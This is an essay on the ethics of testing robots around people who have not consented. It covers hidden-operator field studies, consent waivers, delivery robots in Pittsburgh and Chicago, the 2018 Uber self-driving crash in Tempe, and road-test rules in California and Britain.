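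If a study uses identifiable private information, it must be impracticable to do the study without the identifying details. The Cornell team could argue that this condition did not apply, since behaviour in a busy plaza is hardly private. If it did apply, the team had a case for keeping faces visible during the analysis, when it matched interviews to clips. That case does not extend to publishing or sharing the footage, and neither paper mentions blurring faces.

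The waiver must not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare. Anyone who disliked the barrels could leave, and most people lost only a few moments. The cameras on the wall are harder to defend. In the field notes, Bu and colleagues recommend concealing sensors in countries where recording in public is legal, partly to avoid "triggering" people who may not want to be recorded. Concealment denies the chance to avoid being recorded to the people most likely to use it.

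Finally, researchers must give subjects additional pertinent information afterwards whenever appropriate. The interviewer could do this for people who stopped to talk, although the papers do not report whether those people learned about the operators. Everyone else left without an explanation. A board has much discretion over when an explanation is "appropriate", and it would be unreasonable to require researchers to follow pedestrians down the street to give one. The researchers could easily have put up a poster at the edge of the plaza after each session, though it might have influenced people who came back the next day.

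On this reading, the board had good grounds to waive advance consent in the plazas, but weaker grounds to allow unannounced cameras. Other boards might well decide differently, because SACHRP once told HHS that boards struggle to work out whether and how to apply the criteria for a full waiver. HHS has since said that it is considering revising the Common Rule to make its terms clearer and its exemptions wider. In June 2026 the Code of Federal Regulations still listed the 2017 revision as the source of the rule's text.

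### Whether hidden operators deceive people

The Cornell team was unwilling to lie to bystanders about the robots. Operators occasionally talked with people who were wondering about the robots and did not realize they were speaking to an operator. The researchers thought that if an operator claimed not to know who owned the barrels, the project would become a deception study. After consulting the university's review office, they decided to tell such people that the robots were part of a university study and offer to answer further questions later.

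Although the team avoided lying, it deceived bystanders in the ordinary sense of the word. It hid the operators so that people would believe something false, and it used one robot to rescue the other partly to protect that belief.

Bu and colleagues accept that someone could call the study deceptive. They reply that the passers-by they did not ask had only trivial interactions with the robots, and they cite a 2013 article by Roseanna Sommers and Franklin Miller on whether researchers may ever leave a deception unexplained. The reply is convincing for a person who glances at a moving barrel and walks on. Her false belief does her no harm, and correcting it would take more of her time than the robot did.

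The reply is weaker for people who act on the false belief. *Peek into the `White-Box'* reports a test in Sydney in which two hidden operators made a robot seem unsure whether it could cross a leafy puddle. The researchers put an "on delivery" sign on the robot so that passers-by would not recognise it as a research prototype. One person helped because they worried that somebody's delivery would be late, and four helped because they thought they were training the robot's software. Helping took only a few seconds, but the staging had given these people their reasons for doing it. The interviewers did not explain the hidden operators when they asked for consent, though they handed out a printed statement with more details about the study.

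### How other field studies treat passers-by

The Cornell procedure is close to normal practice in the field. Yu, Balci and colleagues (2026), in *Animated Public Furniture as an Interaction Mediator*, tested robotic benches in the arcade of a university library for 26 hours over five days. Two of the three benches could move, and they lined up in front of a sculpture to encourage people to sit down and look at it. The operators stood out of sight behind reflective glass. They moved the benches 98 times, and the team interviewed 55 individuals or groups. As in New York and Sydney, the researchers asked interviewees for consent to the interviews but did not ask for consent from people the camera recorded incidentally.

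In the airport study, which had no hidden operators, the researchers wore signs with a camera symbol, the words "recording for research" and a university logo, and they held their cameras where people could see them.

| Study | Notices | Recording | Faces | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trash barrels, Bu and colleagues | None, to avoid influencing people | Visible cameras on the robots, two little-noticed ones on a wall | No mention of blurring; permission sought for images | No procedure described |
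| Stuck robot, *Peek into the `White-Box'* | A misleading "on delivery" sign | Camera about 5 metres away, sound through a video call | Blurred | No procedure described |
| Benches, Yu and colleagues | None described | Camera about 5 metres away | Blurred | Some climbed on or rode the benches; no procedure described |
| Airport cleaners, *Walking with Robots* | Signs on the researchers and the robot | Handheld cameras in view, one on a robot | Blurred | A mother and child appear in the analysis; no procedure described |

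Children are the most obvious omission, because a young child generally cannot give legally effective consent, and a friendly request after the encounter is not enough unless a parent is there to answer it. Children sat on moving benches in two cases. The benches moved at only 18 centimetres a second, but when three people put a leg in the way, the bench kept pushing for a while before it stopped. At the airport, a cleaning robot stopped in front of a mother and child, then set off again as they walked round it, and the mother pulled the child along almost at a run to get past.

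The benches and airport papers both justify not asking passers-by for consent partly by citing earlier field research, including a paper based on the New York trash barrels. Such a precedent shows that reviewers have accepted the practice before, but not that it suits a new robot in a new place. A convention can spread this way without anybody arguing for it again.

The checklist by Liang and colleagues could break that habit. Its 48 topics are grouped by whether they come up before, during or after a deployment. Researchers should plan consent early, move data protection signs that are hard to see, and give the public a way to request the removal of their data. They should also be ready to explain what the robot is doing if someone asks, and blur faces before transferring files. A team that followed the checklist would have had to tell people in the plazas about the cameras.

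But the checklist is a memory aid, and its compilers did not want it to be prescriptive, so teams are free to skip topics. Their paper does not cover when a robot test requires consent in advance or how to deal with children. One researcher they consulted wanted to add a cover story to explain eye-tracking equipment to the public, which suggests that a team could use the list to mislead people as well as to inform them.

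### Whether researchers should leave people unasked

There are strong practical reasons not to ask everyone for consent. In Sydney, about 28 people a minute passed the busiest site. Based on the average counts at the three sites, roughly 13,000 people walked past the robot during the study. Stopping all of them to discuss consent would have disturbed the place far more than the robot did. Asking for names would also have created a list of people who had been there, which the researchers did not otherwise need.

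Notices can also spoil results, as the church pilot suggested, and the knowledge from these tests is useful to the public. In the field notes, Bu and colleagues warn that without early tests, governments may write rules for robots in public spaces only after companies have deployed many of them.

These are good reasons not to seek consent from everyone, but they do not justify telling people nothing. A sign takes time only from people who choose to read it. At the airport, the researchers announced the recording, and nobody approached them to ask questions or to withdraw. The team still filmed people dodging, waiting and staring. But that study needed only natural movement, so it cannot show how a sign would affect people deciding whether to talk to a trash barrel robot.

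Leaving out a notice also changes behaviour. In *Too good to be true* (Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck, 2024), a person or a robot offered people either a cookie or a cookie with two dollars. Adding the money made people less likely to accept, even from the robot, because they suspected a hidden catch when nobody explained the generosity. The man in New York who demanded to know who was behind the barrels may have been reacting partly to the lack of an answer. A robot deployed by a city or company would probably carry a name or logo, as commercial pavement robots often do, so a study of unlabelled robots may overstate how suspicious or confused people would be.

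Asking for consent only afterwards also biases the research, because the people who object most are the most likely to have left. Their views are missing from the interviews even when their images remain in the footage.

A team could give people some choice and still observe most of what it wants to. It could announce the cameras without explaining the robot, put a contact address on the barrel, and have the operators stop when a child comes close without an adult. It could also post a sign at half of its sessions and compare them with the rest. None of these four teams did so, and the belief that a sign would ruin such a study rests mostly on researchers' expectations and a few informal observations.

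## Delivery robots on pavements

Research ethics boards rarely oversee companies that deliver food by robot. A city or university allows the robots, and people on the pavement encounter them whether they want to or not. The robotic trash barrels in New York ran for about 20 hours in total, but a commercial fleet may use the same streets every day for years.

### A blocked kerb ramp in Pittsburgh

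In August 2019 Starship Technologies, which makes knee-high, six-wheeled robots, announced a delivery service at the University of Pittsburgh. The university presented the plan at a neighbourhood meeting that month, and the city issued a three-month permit, according to OPDC, a local planning and development group. Trial runs with about 25 robots began in October.

On 21 October Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing Forbes Avenue. A robot stood motionless on the kerb ramp, the short slope that lets wheels get from the road to the pavement. In an essay excerpted by NCDJ, a centre for disability journalism, she recalls sitting in the street as the traffic light turned green. She got out of the road by driving her chair up the kerb beside the ramp, which jolted her painfully and could have left her stuck halfway.

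Ackerman described the incident on Twitter that afternoon. Pitt replied within two hours that it had paused testing, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019). Starship apologised the next day and blamed a mapping error at that crossing, where its robots should wait behind the ramp. Moss reports in *Food robot testing has resumed* that Starship's second statement, issued that evening, contained no apology and described camera footage of Ackerman travelling "past the robot without stopping".

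The two accounts agree that Ackerman reached the pavement but conflict on whether she had to stop in the road. The footage might have settled this, but Starship held it, and the student newspaper could report only the company's description. A person may also be able to get past a robot without being able to use the ramp. Starship changed its map to leave more room at the crossing.

Wheelchair users also reported problems that month that a mapping error at one crossing cannot explain. Heather Tomko, a graduate student, said a robot in the middle of the pavement had blocked her elsewhere on campus the same day. The Spoon's *Starship's robots pulled from University of Pittsburgh after accessibility incident* mentions a third woman, Alisa Grishman, who had the same problem earlier in October. Starship said it had tested its robots with British disability organisations, but those tests were unlikely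 to reveal an error in the map of a Pittsburgh street.

Testing resumed on the Friday, under human supervision. Martines reports in *Food delivery robots return to Pitt campus* that Pitt asked people to send feedback directly to Starship, so the company received the complaints about its own robots. Ackerman got the test stopped for four days through publicity, but she had no formal power to stop it. Grishman's encounter had not led to a pause.

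### Why accessibility law helps where consent rules do not

Consent rules would have done little for Ackerman. Starship was testing a product, and even in a federally funded study of navigation software, she would probably not have counted as a human subject. A notice or consent form would not have cleared the ramp either.

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 forbids state and local governments to exclude disabled people from public services, and federal regulations require those governments to keep accessible features, such as ramps, usable. Girma (2020), a deafblind lawyer who once waited with her guide dog in front of a robot that would not move, notes that disabled activists were already protesting for access in the 1960s and 1970s.

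The duty to keep pavements accessible applies whether or not a robot's journey counts as research and regardless of whose data the company keeps. Other residents cannot waive it by voting for robots. A wheelchair user can go to court over an inaccessible route without waiting to be hit. The legal test is whether she can get through, which a court can check more easily than whether a crowd of strangers consented.

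The duty to keep pavements accessible protects only some bystanders, and only from some effects. It does not help a pedestrian who objects to being filmed. The regulations allow isolated or temporary interruptions to access during maintenance and repairs. A waiting robot is neither maintenance nor repair, but a court might still think a single short wait too slight to matter. The duty also falls mainly on the city, and a lawsuit takes too long to help someone blocked by a robot waiting at a traffic light.

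A city can set conditions on delivery robots before one leaves a pedestrian stuck. In Washington, DC, operators had to pass a field test of how their robots behave around disabled pedestrians before they got a permit, according to the city's transport department. For the first three months, each operator may run at most 25 robots, in zones of up to one square mile. It may expand only if those early operations meet the permit's terms.

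Delivery robots can also burden disabled pedestrians who are unable to use the service. Tomko pointed out that the robots at Pitt were several feet below her reach, so she could not have collected a meal from one.

### The work of letting a robot pass

Most encounters are much milder than Ackerman's. For *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2023) recorded about 12 hours of video of Starship robots over three days in the English towns of Milton Keynes and Northampton, and studied it moment by moment.

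In one clip a window cleaner stops work to make room for an approaching robot. When the robot slows down, the cleaner tells it to hurry up and gives it a little kick. Someone who saw only the kick might call it robot abuse, although the encounter began with a favour. In another clip a man delivering food to a restaurant pulls his trolley out of a robot's way three times in about ten seconds, and waits for the robot to leave before putting down a traffic cone. Two people walking side by side fall into single file and squeeze past a lamppost. A pedestrian behind a robot almost trips when it brakes at markings on the ground, although nothing is in its path.

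Pedestrians move trolleys and turn sideways to let delivery robots pass. Pelikan and colleagues call this accommodation work, and argue that people on the street in effect grant the robots passage. A delivery that looks autonomous to the customer depends partly on this unpaid help from strangers. The researchers add that accommodation "does not imply acceptance". A company therefore cannot treat a lack of conflict as a sign that pedestrians agree to its robots, since people may be stepping aside only to avoid being hit by a 35-kilogram machine.

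The researchers picked clips to show how people accommodate robots, so their study does not measure how often people do so. Marohn (2025), in *Navigating Shared Space*, counted responses in only 25 encounters with delivery robots in West Hollywood, California. Eleven people veered, five slowed or stopped, and nine did not noticeably change course.

Each adjustment a pedestrian makes for a robot is tiny, but a fleet causes a great many. If 100 robots each pass 500 people a day and delay each person by two seconds on average, pedestrians lose a total of 100,000 seconds, or nearly 28 hours, every day. Having fewer delivery cars may justify this, but nobody can judge that until someone measures the delay.

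### Chicago's pilot

In July 2022 Chicago's mayor, Lori Lightfoot, introduced an ordinance for a small two-year pilot of delivery robots, which the law calls personal delivery devices (City of Chicago, 2022). The city wanted to find out whether robots could safely replace vehicle trips without inconveniencing other people on the pavement. The city council approved the ordinance that year. The consumer protection department licenses the companies and manages the terms with the transport department.

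Coco Robotics got its licence in November 2024 and began in two wards near the centre of Chicago. Serve Robotics followed in September 2025 with 50 robots across much of the North and West Sides. By spring 2026 the two companies had about 100 robots in the city, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say*. Both companies told CBS News that their robots go no faster than five miles an hour and slow down near pedestrians (*Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*). Their permits require them to report injuries.

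Chicago resident Josh Robertson liked the idea of the robots until he met one on a walk with his family and they all instinctively got out of its way. He started a petition to pause them until the city published its findings on safety and accessibility, held a public hearing and set clear rules. By 8 December 2025 the petition had more than 2,350 signatures and over 350 incident reports, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025).

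Most of the complaints CBS News described were about robots that stopped in the middle of a pavement or crossing. Some came from people with wheelchairs, walkers or crutches, and some reported collisions. Anthony Jonas turned a corner, stumbled over a robot and hit his eyelid on its visibility flag. He needed stitches and was seeking legal action. The complaints came from people who signed a petition against the robots, who are not a cross-section of pedestrians, so they can't be used to estimate an accident rate. They do show problems that an injury count would miss, such as a robot blocking a wheelchair user without hurting them.

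The city departments answered that they were monitoring the pilot and assessing its benefits and risks. Serve argued that its robots make streets safer by replacing two-ton cars, and Coco offered to meet Robertson. Coco's Zach Rash told the New York Review of Architecture, for *Waymo Money, Waymo Problems*, that a robot will move out of the way of a wheelchair. If the pavement is too narrow, a remote operator turns the robot round and finds the next gap where it fits. This procedure is sensible, but it depends on the robot or the operator noticing the wheelchair in time.

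In March 2026, robots broke the glass of bus shelters, Government Technology reported, and Serve changed how its robots behave near shelters. At the end of August, a group of Coco robots all rerouted at once and blocked a pavement. The company attributed this to a deployment error and apologised for the inconvenience (ABC7 San Francisco, *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'*, 2026).

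Residents had most influence through their local representatives. Daniel La Spata, the alderman (council member) for the 1st Ward, asked residents whether the robots should expand there. According to Futurism's *You've Been Served*, roughly 500 people replied, and 83.7% of them strongly disagreed with the expansion. La Spata refused it in the 1st Ward Newsletter's *Delivery Robots in the 1st Ward* (2026), but let Coco stay in the small part of the ward where it already operated. Bill Conway, the alderman whose ward hosted the first robots, said he had received only a handful of questions.

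### Whether a city can agree for its pedestrians

There is a good case for letting a council decide whether to allow delivery robots, as it does with roadworks, instead of giving every pedestrian a veto. Voters can remove a council that chooses badly, and a council can demand information and set conditions that no pedestrian could negotiate alone. Chicago's pilot also lapses after May 2027 unless the council acts.

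Consent has to be informed, but the Chicago council approved the pilot more than two years before Coco's robots arrived, so it could not have known how they would behave in crowds or snow. That would matter less if the city had published findings during the pilot. When Grocery Dive covered the plan, an official expected a mid-pilot assessment, but in December 2025 residents were still petitioning for the safety data.

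Bystanders find it harder to withdraw from a robot trial than to agree to one. *1st ward alderman slams brakes on sidewalk robots after neighborhood revolt* (Hoodline, 2026) reports that an alderman can limit where the robots run in a ward, but a pedestrian can only write to her alderman or take another street. If she stands in a robot's way, she may be arrested, as a 78-year-old retired professor was in October 2026 (Wilkins, 2026, *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot*). Residents of the 1st Ward had more say because their alderman asked them, but the 500 who volunteered answers are only about one per cent of a Chicago ward. Visitors, commuters and children also use the pavements but have no vote.

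A majority also cannot very well consent to a danger that falls mostly on a minority. If 95 people in 100 enjoy cheap deliveries and five find the kerb ramps blocked, a vote will reflect what the 95 want. The ADA matters here because it does not leave the five people's access to a vote.

Illinois law requires a company to give written notice and get written consent before it collects scans of a person's face or hand geometry. Oberoi reports in *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies* that two customers filed proposed class actions against Coco and Serve under this law in October 2026. The customers allege that the robots also scan people they pass on the pavement. Both companies deny the allegations. If the law covers such scans, it would in practice forbid them, because no company could get written consent from everyone its robots pass.

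A council's permission can reasonably cover the small inconveniences of sharing a pavement, provided that the council publishes what it learns and can end the trial. It cannot replace individuals' rights to a passable route or to control over their biometric data. Permission is also weaker where the city had little say. By 2021 ten states and Washington, D.C. had passed laws explicitly allowing the robots, according to Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* (2021), and a city that must admit them under state law has hardly agreed to them. In Pittsburgh there was a city permit and a neighbourhood meeting, but the partner that invited the robots was a university, which most people on Forbes Avenue had no part in choosing.

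### What current rules leave out

In September 2025 MassRobotics, a robotics centre in Boston, hosted a workshop on robots in public places with two standards bodies and the Urban Robotics Foundation. The workshop concluded that most existing rules treat robots as products, vehicles or pilot projects. None of these categories fits a machine that moves among people who have not opted in and have no training. Product rules can cover a robot's brakes, for example, but they offer little guidance on where it should wait at a crossing.

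The workshop proposed that cities register robots and make them identifiable, set basic safety requirements, and adapt operating rules to the place and time of day. It also called for standard incident reports, backed by limited "black box" data from the robot. Such data could have helped settle the dispute between Ackerman and Starship, if someone outside the company could see it. Emergency crews should be able to identify a robot quickly and intervene. The workshop also held that robots, not bystanders, should have to adapt, which is nearly the opposite of what Pelikan and colleagues filmed.

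These proposals would make robots safer and easier to trace, but would not let a neighbourhood refuse the robots. The workshop saw the main risk as governance that moves too slowly to earn public trust, and assumed that the robots will stay. The organisers' account of who attended lists government, industry, healthcare, planning and standards bodies, but not disability groups. The organisers later invited accessibility advocates to comment.

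### When a pilot becomes a service

The test at Pitt ended fairly clearly in January 2020, when the service opened with 30 robots and seven campus restaurants. WPXI's *Robots delivering food on Pitt's campus* described it as fully operational after a test phase. From then on, the robots that students met were part of an ordinary business.

Chicago's programme is still legally a pilot, but it has looked like a commercial operation from the start. Coco wanted a permanent presence within weeks of arriving, according to Food On Demand's *Coco delivery bots update tech and expand to Chicago*. In December 2026, during the pilot, Serve expanded to three South Side areas with more than 48,000 residents, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026). When a trial grows before the city has published its results, it is hard to distinguish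 from a commercial launch, and every new customer and restaurant makes it harder for the council to let the programme lapse.

Experimentation can also continue after the trial ends. Coco's robots record constantly, and the company uses the footage to develop software that steers them without a human operator. The people filmed are therefore helping to develop the next version of the product. This would continue if the council made the service permanent in 2027, but there would no longer be a trial with a set date for review.

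## The Uber test crash in Tempe and the permits for road tests

A car on a road test can kill a pedestrian, while a delivery robot delays most pedestrians by only a few seconds. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed, but the employee had been looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show.

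Herzberg had not agreed to take part in a test, and Arizona had not asked Uber to show that the test was safe. The fullest account of her death is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent others, but does not decide who is legally at fault.

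### The last six seconds

Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own driving software, along with cameras, radars and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The software gave each object it detected a label, such as vehicle, pedestrian or bicycle. It then predicted where the object would go, based on the label and the object's earlier positions.

Two design choices made the software bad at predicting Herzberg's path. Whenever an object's label changed, the software treated the object as new and did not use its earlier positions. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and Herzberg was 380 feet from the nearest one. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 miles an hour, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian.

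| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car |
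| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the software relabeled her, it discarded the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. It planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds it no longer could.

Uber had programmed the car to hold off braking for one second after it detected an emergency. Engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily, and the pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. But the car did not alert the operator when the pause began. After the pause, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. By then hard braking could not prevent it, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown instead of braking hard to reduce the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles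 an hour.

The Volvo's factory emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the software was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The factory system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulations assumed perfect sensors. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing body, restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard car either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

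### The operator and the company

According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. While the car was moving, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she kept her phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes and looked up again about one second before the impact.

Uber banned operators from using phones and pointed a camera at each of them, but supervisors rarely checked the video. When they did, usually after somebody reported a problem, they found offenders. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash.

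Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log the software's mistakes. It then gave operators a tablet that made logging easier, and it cut the crew to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The remaining operator had to look away from the road at times to use the tablet, and there was no colleague to spot a hazard or object if the operator used a phone.

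People are poor at monitoring a machine that seldom fails. Researchers call this automation complacency and have found it in air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring. The Tempe operator had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. Complacency increases as the machine becomes more reliable, so a safety driver protects bystanders least when the software fails too rarely to hold the driver's attention but still makes fatal mistakes.

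Uber could have foreseen the danger to someone like Herzberg. It trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummy pedestrians, some of which crossed away from crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing this way on the road. By the measures that SACHRP proposed for people who are not research subjects, the harm was foreseeable, severe and causally close to the test. Yet Uber had no safety plan for the whole programme and no dedicated safety manager.

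### Who answered for the death

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. Signs on the central reservation directed pedestrians to the crosswalk, although a brick pattern there looked like a path. Tests of Herzberg's blood found methamphetamine at a level that strongly suggested impairment.

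Herzberg's mistake matters more in explaining the crash than in judging the test. Pedestrians cross in the wrong place every day, some of them drunk or on drugs, and a car that is safe only around careful people is not ready for city streets. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, stressed her responsibility for her own safety in a concurring statement, but he also called the crash "predictable and avoidable".

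Uber reached a settlement with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks. In 2019 prosecutors decided that they had no basis for charging the company with a crime. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. A court punished only this employee, who had not chosen the software's braking rules, the size of the crew or the level of supervision. Herzberg's family could not have relied on the NTSB's findings in a lawsuit, because federal law bars the agency's reports from civil actions for damages.

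In 2015, Arizona's governor issued an order that let companies test self-driving cars without applying for a permit, as long as somebody inside or outside the car could direct it if necessary. A second order, from 1 March 2018, required companies to confirm in writing that their cars met some basic conditions, but only for tests with nobody on board. Uber always had an operator in the car, so it filed nothing. The state relied on the operator as its main safeguard without checking how Uber trained or supervised her. Uber halted its road tests the day after the crash, and the governor suspended its permission to test a week later.

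### What became of the recommendations

The NTSB wanted someone outside the company to review a test before it began. It recommended that Arizona require an application with a plan for preventing crashes and keeping operators attentive, and that a group of experts review the application. It asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to urge other states to do the same. It also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to make developers submit safety reports, which the agency would then evaluate. Such reports were voluntary, and only 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California. In its letters, the NTSB (2019) asked for replies within 90 days.

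NHTSA (2020) declined, saying that it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate such reports and that voluntary disclosure was the quickest route to transparency and safety. The lack of consensus is a real difficulty, because there was no agreed measure of how well a car perceives its surroundings. But an agency does not need such a measure to ask how a company keeps its operators awake and off their phones, and asking would have exposed much of what went wrong in Tempe.

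Federal policy has moved towards collecting information after crashes. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems. According to the law firm Covington, the separate safety reports were still voluntary in spring 2026, and NHTSA neither approves nor comments on them.

Arizona had changed nothing by the time the NTSB finished its investigation in November 2019, and another company could still have tested there as Uber had. Pennsylvania reacted more quickly, publishing guidance in July 2018 that asked for either a second operator or extra driver training for tests at more than 25 miles an hour. Officials there told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had influenced them significantly. Applying for a permit remained voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied, and the state asked each of them for more information before approving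 anything.

Uber accepted much of the criticism. It resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car, a camera system that alerted a supervisor when the driver looked away, and Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It also planned to have a full safety management system by 2024, but in December 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora.

### What stands in for consent on the road

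Instead of asking road users for consent, authorities rely on some mix of permits, trained safety drivers, insurance, incident reports and staged testing. Authorities can use incident reports to decide when to intervene, and staged testing requires a company to gain some experience before it removes the safety driver.

California has gone furthest among the US states. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, described in its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must first test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to run a commercial service. In each testing phase, a light vehicle must cover 50,000 miles, and a heavy one, weighing more than 10,000 pounds, must cover 500,000. The state had not previously allowed driverless heavy vehicles. Covington notes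 that only 200,000 of a heavy vehicle's million test miles must be driven in California, so people in other states may bear most of the risk from testing trucks for Californian roads.

The company must also submit a safety case, a structured document that argues, with evidence, that its hardware, software and operations are safe. The case must cover at least 14 areas, and the DMV judges its substance and can bring in outside experts. This is close to the review that the NTSB had wanted from Arizona. The standard of judgement is the weak point, because the DMV can refuse or revoke a permit if a vehicle poses an "unreasonable risk", but the rules don't define the term or set a figure like those aviation authorities use for the risk to people beneath drones and rockets.

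Companies must show that they can pay damages, through insurance, their own funds or a bond. They must report collisions, miles driven, system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck. California had long asked for a yearly count of how often drivers or software switched the self-driving system off, and critics complained that this rewarded companies for leaving the system on in doubtful situations. Counting hard braking may create a similar incentive, since the Tempe car's tendency to avoid braking would have kept its count low.

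The DMV can restrict a fleet's size, speed, location or operating weather without shutting it down. Police can issue a notice to the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. Local emergency officials can order a fleet out of an area, and the company must then direct its cars to leave within two minutes. Residents have no comparable power. The rules may change, because the Teamsters union has promised to sue and some state and federal politicians have promised to overturn them.

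### Informing the public in Britain

In Britain, a company needs no permit for a trial under the government's *Code of Practice*, last updated in November 2023. The law requires a roadworthy vehicle, insurance and a driver or operator who is ready to take control, either in the car or remotely. The company is also expected to write a safety case, but no official has to approve it.

The British code recommends that companies publish a short version of the safety case, explain the trial to the public and name a contact who is easy to reach. It also recommends that they consider how the trial affects children, cyclists, horse riders and people with poor sight, hearing or mobility. Following this advice would let residents find out about a trial, and whom to complain to, before the cars arrive. California's DMV must give public notice before it grants a deployment permit, but by then the company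 has finished the required test miles.

This is still only advice, although a court may consider a company's failure to follow it. The code places the explanation within a "public relations and communications strategy", and the first purpose it lists is to educate people about the potential benefits. A company could follow that advice with a promotional leaflet that leaves out how the car might fail. A resident who reads the full safety case and finds it unconvincing can complain but cannot stop the trial. A local authority that thinks a trial unsuitable can suggest alternatives.

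The code also recommends that companies monitor safety drivers for distraction, consider using more than one, and complete closed-track tests before testing on public roads. These measures would have addressed faults in Uber's programme. Arizona's rules for cars with an operator contained nothing similar.

UK law has since added a permit for automated passenger services. The regulations came into force on 15 May 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. The UK government's *Automated passenger service permits* (2026) explains that a service resembling a taxi needs the consent of the licensing authority in each area where it will run. The authority has six weeks to answer. If it doesn't reply, or refuses without written reasons, the law treats it as having consented.

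This is a weak form of collective consent. A council consents by default if it misses a deadline, and it has no duty to consult residents. It also need not consider whether the car can drive safely, because national agencies deal with that. A council can still refuse a service for local reasons, which Tempe could not do under the governor's orders, and the applicant has no specific right of appeal.

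Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that no one was using the new route when the city's first robotaxi service opened in September 2026. Uber and the British company Wayve licensed their cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, which must have a human driver. Transport for London approved up to 15 cars for a one-year trial, and customers who are offered one can switch to a conventional ride before it arrives, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*. People who cross the road in front of the car are not offered a choice. Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) includes a photograph of a driver holding his hands ready to intervene, the same posture that Uber's rules required in Tempe.

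Under a 2018 UK law, the insurer must pay for an accident that an officially listed vehicle causes while driving itself. But in a trial with a safety driver, the UK government considers the driver responsible, as anybody else at the wheel would be. If a crash like the one in Tempe happened in Britain, the case could therefore again focus on an employee. Parliament's wider scheme, which makes a company responsible for how a self-driving vehicle behaves, should take full effect in the second half of 2027.

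### What 50,000 miles can prove

California's mileage requirements sound demanding, but they reveal almost nothing about deaths. Suppose a car causes fatal crashes at random, at an average rate of r deaths per mile. The chance that it covers n miles without a death is e^(−rn). To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians commonly look for the rate at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

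e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. If nothing happens in n miles, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n.

After the 50,000-mile stage for light vehicles, if there are no deaths, the bound is 3/50,000, or 6,000 deaths per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the United States have recently averaged about 1.2, so the clean record cannot rule out a death rate 5,000 times the human average. A company would need 250 million miles without a death to bring the bound down to the human rate. For heavy vehicles, a 500,000-mile stage without a death lowers the bound to 600 deaths per 100 million miles, still 500 times the general human average.

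The bound is this high because a test of 50,000 miles could hardly reveal such a danger, not because the car is likely to be that dangerous. An average human driver would cover that distance without a death 99.94% of the time. A car 100 times as deadly would still do so about 94% of the time, and one 1,000 times as deadly would do so more than half the time.

Safety for bystanders is even harder to show, because most people killed on the road are not pedestrians. If pedestrians make up a fifth of road deaths, as they roughly do in the US, a company would need to drive about 1.25 billion miles without killing one to show by this method that its cars are as safe for pedestrians as human drivers are.

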